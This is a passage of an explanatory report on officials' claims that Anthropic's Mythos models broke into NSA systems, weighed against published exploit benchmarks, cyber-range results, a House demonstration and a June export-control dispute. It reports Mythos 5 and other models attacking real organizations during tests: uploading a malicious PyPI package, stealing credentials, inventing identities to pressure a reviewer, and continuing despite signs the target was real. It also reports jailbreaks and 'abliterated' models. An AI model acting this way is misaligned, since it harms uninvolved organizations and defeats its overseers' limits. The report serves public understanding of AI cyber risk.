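These details matter because very different tests can produce the same headline. Suppose an agency has 100 classified systems and Mythos finds serious flaws in 90 of them within six hours.

In one version of this test, 90 of the systems run the same file-sharing program. The testers put its source code on a separate machine and ask Mythos to examine it. In six hours, it finds one serious flaw. The testers use their records to identify the 90 systems and report them all as vulnerable. Mythos has not accessed any of them, and the settings on some may make the flaw harmless. The agency must install the same repair on all 90 systems.

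In another version, the testers give Mythos an ordinary employee's account on the live network, with no source code, and leave the usual monitoring on. The model probes the other systems and finds a different weakness in each of 90 systems. One system accepts a default password, and another has missed two years of updates. The agency needs 90 different repairs and also has to ask why its security staff noticed nothing while an ordinary account examined almost every machine on the network.

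The first result is mainly evidence that Mythos reads code well. If the program is a commercial product, the result also matters outside the agency, because a foreign government could buy a copy, search it with a similar model and find the same flaw. That government would still need a way into the classified network, but it could attack any company that runs the program on internet-connected machines. The second result is mainly evidence of poor internal defenses. A disloyal employee with access to such a model could do great damage there, but outsiders would learn little they could use elsewhere.

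The official's statement that Mythos found vulnerabilities within hours would be accurate in both cases. "Broke into" would be wrong in the first case and premature in the second, since finding a default password is not logging in with it. But a general who heard "90 out of 100 in six hours" could easily have said "broke into" in conversation, whichever test his staff had run.

### Outside interpretations

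Because so little information is available, outsiders have guessed at the details. As far as is known, none of those described here had seen the test, so their views are conjecture, even when based on experience with similar systems.

Many programmers who discussed Warner's remark online thought the result was stronger evidence of the networks' weakness than of Mythos's skill. They argued that classified systems rely heavily on isolation and run a lot of old commercial software, so any competent tester with access could break into them. One anonymous commenter claimed to have reported a simple flaw that let ordinary users gain extra privileges on an unclassified and a secret military network. As far as the commenter knew, nobody fixed it, because the repair would have interfered with updates to older software. The claim can't be verified, but it fits the general problem of slow repairs on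 isolated networks.

Another commenter suspected that "broke into" was a loose term for finding any bug, including bugs that only crash a program. The official's distinction between finding and exploiting flaws partly supports this idea. The idea fits less well with the alarm the Times reported among the NSA's analysts, who see software bugs every day and would be unlikely to worry about a list of crashes.

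Several people argued that other models would have done just as well once inside. In a June letter quoted by the Associated Press, more than 100 security specialists opposed the export order and called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, but "not uniquely good at these tasks." Many signatories had relevant experience because they regularly used other models for security audits, but they were also trying to persuade the government to lift the order. Their letter was about the models in general, not the classified systems.

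The opposing argument is that a small difference in skill can matter a great deal when an attack takes several steps. Suppose a break-in requires five successful steps. A model with a 90% chance of success at each step will complete all five in about 59% of attempts, while one with a 60% chance will complete them in about 8%. The weaker model can try again, but on a monitored network each failure is another chance for someone to notice. This argument applies to the NSA's test only if the red team asked Mythos for a complete attack, not just a list of flaws.

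Kiteworks assumes that the NSA exercise produced a complete attack. Its post presents the exercise as an example of how AI models can combine several vulnerabilities into a path through layered defenses, work that once required senior specialists. The idea is technically reasonable, since Anthropic says Mythos Preview had done something similar on a single Linux machine. But the officials' accounts don't mention any such path through the classified systems, and Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about such attacks.

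### The NSA's network trouble in November

On Tuesday, November 17, 2026, the NSA's classified network NSA Net began to fail intermittently, a problem that might seem connected with the test. The agency told staff at its Maryland headquarters to stagger their arrivals and had closed the site to most employees by the evening. Matishak reported the next day that the network was working again, but that managers were still limiting how many people came in because logging in strained the network most. A source said the agency's classified national security work had continued uninterrupted.

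Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to maintenance affecting PHP, a common programming language. A vulnerability prompted the work, but as of November 18 it was unknown whether a person or an AI model had discovered it. Even if a model found it, the discovery could have come from almost anywhere, because PHP runs on a large share of the world's websites. The outage is therefore not evidence of what Mythos found in the spring. But routine maintenance was enough to keep much of the NSA's workforce at home, which shows why the agency might have preferred to run the test on a copy.

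## What other tests of Mythos showed

Unlike the NSA, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have described their tests of Mythos in some detail. None of the tests involved a classified system, but the results include figures for the two steps that the officials' accounts left unclear: turning a flaw into a working exploit, and using exploits to take over a network.

### Anthropic's results in April

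*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) is Anthropic's own account of its testing, published on April 7, the day the company announced the model. The researchers placed a program and its source code in a sealed software environment with no internet connection and gave Mythos Preview a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check its guesses, and produced either a bug report or a statement that it had found nothing. Many copies worked at once, each starting from a different file, and a final copy filtered out trivial findings.

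This method uncovered the flaws in operating systems and browsers that Anthropic cited when it restricted the model. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would let an attacker crash machines remotely. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

The model had more mixed success in turning flaws into exploits. On FreeBSD, a related system, it found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gives an outsider complete control of a server. This took several hours, with no human help after the first request. On Linux, it found flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but Linux's several layers of protection kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. It did much better when it started from an ordinary user's account on the machine,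 combining two to four flaws at a time to build nearly a dozen working exploits. The NSA red team's results may therefore have depended as much on the access it started with as on the model's skill.

Carlini and colleagues do not give the overall share of flaws that Mythos Preview could exploit, but narrower tests give some indication. From a list of 100 known Linux flaws, the model chose 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those succeeded. It also wrote 181 working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 wrote two in several hundred attempts. According to *Firefox 147*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's test design, the Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox and other defenses, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a user's computer.

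In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on two harder tests from university researchers. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview managed to run code of its own choosing on 21 of them, and no other model in the same setup managed this on any. ExploitGym has 898 known flaws in widely used software and allows two hours for each, with some protections switched off. Mythos Preview exploited 157, or about 17%, while Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Anthropic ran the Claude trials on both tests, and ExploitBench's creators verified the results on that test.

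In ExploitGym, the model usually failed to exploit a flaw within two hours, even when the testers had described the flaw to it. This fits the June 23 official's distinction between finding flaws within hours and exploiting them within hours.

Anthropic's staff chose the targets and built the testing setup. For some browser attacks, the model produced the central exploit by itself, and researchers then worked with it to make the attack more serious. Human contractors reviewed 198 of its bug reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Outsiders could check little of this in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and Anthropic withheld the details. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has since backed up the claims about finding flaws. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that a single release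 fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified by Mythos Preview, compared with 22 that Opus 4.6 had found earlier.

Carlini and colleagues also wrote that the model had produced exploits in hours that expert penetration testers said would have taken them weeks. Warner made almost the same comparison two months later. That may be a coincidence, but by June Anthropic was already using "hours, not weeks" to describe how fast Mythos could find flaws and write some exploits.

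### The simulated corporate network

AISI tested whether Mythos Preview could go from single exploits to control of a network. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, is the closest published parallel to what Warner described. AISI first gave the model short exercises that required breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025.

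The harder test, "The Last Ones," used a cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks. It imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model started with access to the network, as the NSA's red teams reportedly did. AISI let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

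Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower," which simulates a site with industrial control equipment, though it got stuck in the office computers before reaching that equipment.

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, but no model had solved the second range before, so the improvement is probably real. The version the NSA used is unknown.

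The best evidence on Mythos 5 is AISI's comparison of it with another model, Claude Opus 5. The blogger onyxdigital, in *It was in the system card*, quotes the findings AISI contributed to Anthropic's July documentation for Opus 5. Opus 5 solved "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10 attempts, and AISI judged its performance comparable to that of Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since reported that a successor, Mythos 5.1, meets or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's internal cybersecurity tests.

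The range was easier to attack than a real network. It had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. Its designers had also built in a route to full control, which a real network may not have. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

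### Break-ins at real organizations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed that three Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organizations during security exercises. The company found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the exercises had left the connection open. The models were running without the classifiers that normally block requests like those in the exercises.

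Mythos 5 was responsible for one of the three cases. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software, because it expected the fictional company in its exercise to install the package. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malicious code. Mythos 5 obtained login details from that system and used them to get further into the security company's infrastructure.

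In the other cases, Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data, and an unreleased research model broke into a company's web application after scanning about 9,000 targets. Anthropic wrote that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not find or use any complex vulnerabilities.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because they had believed what Anthropic told them. In September it largely withdrew that explanation, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It considered Mythos 5 the most worrying case. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the target was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked, stopping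 only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. METR, an independent AI evaluator, agreed to investigate all four.

AISI had a similar problem in its own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on August 4, counts 19 unapproved actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was not another misconfigured test.

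The main difference from the NSA's authorized test is that the outside organizations had not given permission. The two that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the activity. The later incidents show that Mythos could go beyond its permitted targets in a badly contained test. They do not show that it did so at the NSA, and no one has suggested that it did.

They are also the only public evidence of Mythos completing a break-in on a live system outside a laboratory. Mythos 5 went from an idea for an attack to a real company's database without human direction, in a run of between 10 and 34 hours. It could use login details and other people's habit of installing software automatically, so it did not need a new software flaw. A list of vulnerabilities can therefore understate how far a model might get. The PyPI route would not work directly on a classified network, because such a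 network has no connection to the public library, but stolen login details are useful on any network that accepts them.

### The charge of hype

Before these disclosures, many people in the security industry thought Anthropic had exaggerated. The Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026), published on July 1, used the phrase "pure hype" in its headline, but the expert's quoted words were milder. The expert, an unnamed industry figure with access to Project Glasswing, said that "some of the public statements were exaggerated," that nobody could simply order the model to hack into critical systems, and that it was "just a model that can do coding tasks better than the previous generation." Anthropic rejected the charge and pointed to the flaws that Glasswing members had already found.

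AISI's results partly contradict him, since Mythos Preview attacked a whole network when instructed to. But that network was small and undefended, so he may still be right about critical systems. He describes the model as a better programmer, and Anthropic explains its security skill the same way. The two sides disagree mostly about how much damage a better programmer can do.

Entrepreneur reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture," or using safety warnings to get rules that would favor it. The accusation is a reason to discount Anthropic's own descriptions of Mythos, but it has little bearing on a score that a government laboratory measured.

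In April, the computer scientist Cal Newport made a more technical argument in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* He pointed out that Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 serious flaws. It had scored 66.6% on a well-known security benchmark, against 83.1% for Mythos Preview, a gain Newport considered solid but incremental. The same figures mean that the failure rate fell by about half. Epoch AI, a research group, later explained that models were scoring close to the maximum on several early benchmarks, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits until newer, harder tests revealed the gap.

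Newport also cited an experiment that Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws, described in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort gave eight small, cheap models the section of FreeBSD code that contained the 17-year-old flaw, and all eight spotted it. Their results varied widely on a much harder OpenBSD flaw, though one small model worked out the whole problem.

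Fort's experiment left out the search, however. Mythos Preview had to find the faulty section among hundreds of files, while Fort gave that section to the small models with some explanation. When he later gave six models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, only one consistently recognized that it was safe. Fort acknowledges that the experiment does not show that small models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves. He argues that a good system around a cheap model can narrow the search, which is plausible, but he did not test it here. His results support the view that many models can now recognize a flaw, but they provide much less evidence about whether those models can use one to break in.

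Comparisons on the same cyber range are more useful. In July the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) joined AISI in testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released models with private weights had solved the range by then, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The testers had switched off those models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same help.

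| Model | Reported in 2026 | Attempts that solved "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 8 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July–August | 1 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview. It did worse than the newer version, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be chance. Mythos had at most a short lead on this kind of attack, but a much clearer advantage in writing exploits. Kimi K3 solved the range once but could not run its own code on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, so a model can evidently get through a weak network without being good at the most difficult kind of exploit.

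AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that the leading models anyone can download performed like private models released four to seven months earlier.

If the NSA's systems resembled the range, a red team using GPT-5.5 might have done nearly as well, and the result would be due more to the state of the networks than to any special ability of Mythos. If the test depended on writing new exploits for well-protected software, Mythos probably made a real difference. The specialists who wrote to the government in June leaned toward the first explanation.

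### Warner's sentence against the published results

"In hours" is the easiest part of the sentence to believe. Several of Anthropic's tests produced both flaws and exploits in that time.

The claim that Mythos "broke into" classified systems is plausible under certain conditions. Mythos could sometimes take full control of a network without human direction if it started inside, the defenses were weak and nobody was watching. A red team could have created similar conditions by giving the model an account and telling the security staff to leave it alone. In that case, AISI's results would make a real break-in unsurprising. No published test shows how Mythos would perform against a monitored network with good internal barriers. The intrusions at outside organizations don't show this either, because the models succeeded there through weak passwords and similar lapses.

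Even the newer Mythos Preview finished the easier range in only 6 of 10 attempts, but a red team can try more than once. At that rate, three independent attempts would succeed at least once about 94% of the time. That estimate is optimistic, because a model that gets stuck at one obstacle may get stuck there again, and real systems differ from one another far more than repeated runs of one simulation do. Success against "almost all" of the systems is still possible if they were weak enough.

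The published tests provide no evidence about whether they were. None included the gateways between classified networks or software that only the government uses. Laboratory scores also can't show how many classified systems the red team tried, and the meaning of "almost all" depends on that number.

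## The demonstration for the House Homeland Security Committee

On May 13, 2026, four weeks before the Senate hearing, Anthropic gave the House Homeland Security Committee a closed-door briefing with a live demonstration of Mythos. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*, citing The Hill, reports that Anthropic's Logan Graham and Josh Tilstra led the briefing. Graham is on the team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, and Tilstra works on national security programs and policy.

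### The briefing on May 13

The main account from that week comes from a House Homeland Security Committee aide who attended and asked not to be named. The aide said that members saw how advanced AI can "identify and reason through software vulnerabilities," and that this showed how urgently federal agencies, including civilian ones, needed access to such models. The committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026), published in late June, gives nearly the same description, so this part of the account no longer depends on an anonymous source. The aide did not say what software Mythos examined or whether it exploited any flaws.

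Several of the members with the most reason to attend were absent. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the committee's senior Democrat, told CyberScoop he couldn't attend, as did Andy Ogles of Tennessee, the Republican chair of the cybersecurity subcommittee. Delia Ramirez of Illinois, that subcommittee's senior Democrat, also missed the session and was due to hear about it from staff.

According to a second unnamed person cited in GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, members discussed keeping the US lead in computing power, denying advanced chips to China, and what such models would mean for water systems and other poorly funded infrastructure. They also asked which agencies were using Mythos and whether the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation was an obstacle elsewhere. At the time, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which the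 committee oversees, reportedly lacked full access to Mythos.

GovExec also reports that Warner had told Politico about a Mythos briefing that Rudd gave him and Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee. If that was the briefing Warner was recalling on June 11, the NSA's test took place by mid-May and almost certainly used Mythos Preview.

Committee Democrats also asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic. A closed-door session excludes the press and the public, but speakers can discuss classified information only if the room is secure and everyone in it has clearance. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reported that committee staff had already received separate classified briefings from Anthropic and OpenAI in April. There is no public sign that the Democrats received the briefing they requested. The committee's late-June summary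 of its work on AI doesn't list one, but it also omits the April staff briefings, so this is weak evidence that none took place.

### The bank

The detail about the bank comes from Garbarino, who described the demonstration about six weeks later on "Fly Out Day," a program by Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress. "They told the model to find a vulnerability in a bank and empty accounts," he said, and Mythos "went and did it." In the version of the quotation that Punchbowl published, Garbarino says only that the model "could" then find and fix the flaw, while the committee's version adds "and it did."

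If he remembered correctly, the demonstration went from a flaw to a working exploit to a theft. The aide did not describe all of those steps, and no official has said that the NSA's test included them all.

No public account identifies the bank or says that it was simulated, but it almost certainly was. Taking money from real customers without permission would be a crime, and Anthropic is very unlikely to have committed one in front of lawmakers. Garbarino also seems to have understood that the theft wasn't real, since he thought the company was warning Congress not to "wait for something like this to happen."

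Anthropic's published research doesn't help to identify the bank. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* notes that none of the examples released with Mythos Preview specifically involved financial institutions. The closest was a browser flaw that would let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. That attack goes through the customer's browser, and reading account data falls well short of being able to take the money. Anthropic probably built a mock bank for the demonstration or used one from an existing exercise.

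Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company's simulations have not always been isolated from real systems, and that the earliest break-in it disclosed in July happened in April. But no description of those cases mentions a bank or stolen money, and a real bank would probably have noticed empty accounts.

A mock bank can be very easy to rob. For example, its website might check that a customer has logged in before making a transfer, but not that the customer owns the account the money comes from. The model could log in as one customer, enter other customers' account numbers in transfer requests, and empty every account. It could then fix the flaw by adding the missing check. This would fit Garbarino's description, though a competent human tester could do it too. A real bank would also have transfer limits, fraud monitoring and staff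 who can stop a suspicious payment. Anthropic may have included defenses like these, but Garbarino didn't mention any.

### What Garbarino concluded

Garbarino mainly concluded that defenders need models like Mythos. He argued that attackers will soon work at "computer speed," so the people protecting government systems and infrastructure can't keep working at human speed and should use such models to repair their systems before an attack. He called Congress "very slow moving" and "usually reactive," and believed Anthropic had put on the demonstration to get Congress to act sooner. He made these remarks while the June 12 order still restricted the company's newest models.

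He did not want AI development to slow down. He wanted the government involved in testing, said that "guardrails have to be in place," and thought federal policy should include preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on AI. He was also "very happy" with Executive Order 14409, which Warner had criticized as too weak. He was less certain about the details, telling Punchbowl, "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is." The News International's *It's scary* (2026), which quotes that remark, adds that he backed a regulatory framework proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

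The demonstration supports some of these positions better than others. Defenders would plainly benefit from a model that can find and repair serious flaws quickly. Whether federal law should preempt state laws is a separate question, because Congress could require testing nationally and leave state laws in place.

Garbarino's worries about utilities complicate even the argument for access. Water and power plants run equipment that was "never supposed to be digital," he said, and some of its flaws may be impossible to fix. If a model finds such a flaw, an attacker can use it to get in, but the operator may have no remedy except to disconnect the machine.

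Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after 'closed-door demo' of new tech* (2026) leaves out both Garbarino's call for defenders to have the models and his opposition to slowing down. His fear was real, since he told Punchbowl that what Mythos could do was "scary." The committee was also selective, but in a way that played down his fear. Its published excerpts apply "scary" only to attacks on infrastructure, and its headline is about defending at computer speed.

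### Mistakes in the coverage

The committee's own page dates the demonstration to May, but two reports on the late-June interview made it sound more recent. The News International wrote on June 28 that Garbarino "emerged visibly shaken after a closed-door demonstration," and Raw Story called the demonstration "recent." A reader who dates it to late June could easily assume that lawmakers saw Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release until June 9, or that they were responding to Warner's claim about classified systems, which he made after the demonstration.

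After its account of the bank, The News International also mentions the FreeBSD flaw from Anthropic's April research, but there is no evidence that the committee saw that example. Raw Story says the June 12 order effectively blocked Mythos's public release, though Anthropic had not planned one.

Raw Story makes a more serious error about kidnapping. Its headline says the demonstration "showed how to kidnap a lawmaker," and the article attributes this to Anthropic, but the Punchbowl sentence it quotes says only that "one unspecified model" produced such a plan in 30 seconds.

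That model probably belonged to a different closed-door session, on April 22, when NCITE, a Department of Homeland Security research center, showed House members "jailbroken" AI. The House Homeland Security Committee republished Politico's report of the session as *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026). In it, Garbarino says he asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer "in under three seconds." NCITE had hidden the models' names, which would explain why the model in Punchbowl's report was "unspecified." The two reported response times differ, but Garbarino gave the shorter one right after the session, when his memory was fresh.

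Mythos was probably not among the models demonstrated in April. NCITE contrasted "censored" models, such as Claude, with "abliterated" ones, in which someone has disabled the refusal mechanism. In its research, it asked one of each kind to plan an attack on the celebrations in Washington for the country's 250th anniversary. The censored model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. Altering a model this way requires a copy of its internal parameters, which Anthropic does not release. The jailbreak behind the June 12 dispute did not alter the model.

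Garbarino may have added to the confusion by drawing on both sessions in one interview. In April he saw a model explain how to commit a crime, and in May he saw one carry out a theft. He told Punchbowl that besides learning from a model how to do something, people can now "tell it to do it for you."

Garbarino seems to be the only member who has described the Mythos demonstration on the record. The second unnamed person called the briefing "productive." Members spoke more freely after the April session. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, found it "very scary," and Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said that models without guardrails had answered even a question about making a nuclear bomb. Few members of Congress could judge whether those answers would have worked.

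Ogles was struck by how easily anyone could get the tools, and told reporters that Congress was "light years behind," according to Axios. He missed the Mythos demonstration but reached a similar view of such models. At his subcommittee's hearing in early June, he said these models could find and exploit unknown flaws "on their own at machine speed," as recorded in the House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026).

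### What a developer's demonstration can establish

If the committee saw what Garbarino described, the demonstration showed that Mythos could, at least in that setting, carry out a theft from a simple instruction and then repair the flaw it had used. Seeing this probably made a stronger impression on members with no technical training than a table of test scores would have. Because the demonstration was live, Anthropic could not have edited out mistakes, though it could have rehearsed.

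Success rates are much harder to show in a demonstration. Suppose Anthropic had prepared ten mock banks, and Mythos could reliably rob only three of them. If the presenters brought one of those three, the demonstration would work every time, and the audience couldn't tell this model from one that could rob all ten. When AISI tested Mythos Preview, it counted failures as well as successes, so its figures are far better evidence of the model's reliability.

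The members probably had nothing to compare Mythos with. An older Claude model or an ordinary scanning tool might have found the same flaw. They would also have struggled to judge how much the presenters had helped by choosing the tools, wording the instructions or pointing the model toward the right part of the system.

Anthropic had good reason to want to impress this audience, because it was fighting the Pentagon's designation in court and wanted other agencies to keep using its models. Members raised that subject at the briefing. It therefore matters who chose the target, though the demonstration wasn't necessarily misleading. The committee would have learned more if CISA had supplied a test system and independent engineers had run several companies' models against it.

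Garbarino says he watched Mythos follow an order to rob a bank, while a Glasswing participant told the Washington Examiner that nobody could simply order it to hack into critical systems. Both accounts can be true, because the bank was a mock one and may have had almost none of a real bank's defenses. The demonstration also shows little about the classified networks in Warner's statement, because Anthropic did not design their defenses and could not adjust them for a demonstration.

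## The export-control order of June 12 and whether the test caused it

The White House and Anthropic were arguing about foreign access to Mythos before the company released Fable 5. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan (2026) summarize in *The week that changed AI*, Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, that would join Project Glasswing. The administration approved the list, then learned that about 50 more had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Wired identified the company as SK Telecom. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it with China.

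White House officials told Axios that they first threatened export controls at this point, around the beginning of June. A source close to Anthropic said in the same article, *They screwed us* (2026), that the company had revoked the access without any such threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

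Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that officials did not object. Anthropic says it had explicit approval.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about another subject. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding that the cyber abilities of all the leading models worried him. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

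The two sides describe Friday differently. An official said the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's source said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat," with no further details. Politico reported that Bessent told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, during one call that he was making a bad decision, as cited in Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

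Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

Americans in the United States could legally have kept using the affected models. But US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so a Canadian on a work visa in Anthropic's offices lost access along with a customer in Toronto. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that only a complete shutdown could ensure compliance. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, because an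 email address and a payment card do not prove citizenship, and an American business may have foreign employees sharing its account. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### The partial restoration and the conditions

Senior Anthropic technical staff went to Washington that weekend. Officials told Axios that Logan Graham, who had helped lead the May demonstration for the House committee, and Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the company's April research on Mythos Preview, would meet the Commerce Department on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had stalled.

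On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of "trusted" US organizations. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew all the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. He wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Reuters, via The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*). Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

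In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the agencies could test both before a broad release. It also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, provide computing power for government research and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse set up under Executive Order 14409. Some of this continued work Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years, so it is hard to tell how much the export-control order added.

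The clearest change was that Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. Officials said they had asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The fix and the negotiations took more than two weeks, so withdrawal was probably the only option Anthropic could have carried out in 90 minutes.

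### How serious the jailbreak was

Trump's adviser David Sacks called the issue "serious" but said it "should be easily resolved." According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and the administration acted reluctantly. Anthropic's source denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. Both accounts could be partly right, since Anthropic did decline to take the model down, arguing that the finding was too minor to require withdrawal.

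In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic wrote that the technique was essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. By June 30 the company had added that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It still considered this routine defensive work. Three less capable models it tested could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

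Anthropic ran those comparisons itself, but it has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a randomly chosen reviewer. Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

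Much of the disagreement is about what it means to get past a safeguard. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. Someone who gets past them may therefore obtain nothing dangerous. It can be fair to call such a bypass minor, but the same method might also work on a dangerous request. Anthropic answered that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, although it expected someone to find one eventually.

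Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others could discover them. If Anthropic's description is right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the last two, because it seems to have been simple. Officials may have been alarmed that the researchers got through so easily, while Anthropic pointed out that they obtained little. On June 12, the industry had no agreed scale for settling the argument.

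Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the technique. Evidence of this would have helped explain the government's hurry, but the basis for the suspicion was unclear. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in its conversations with the company.

### The claim that the NSA's test prompted the order

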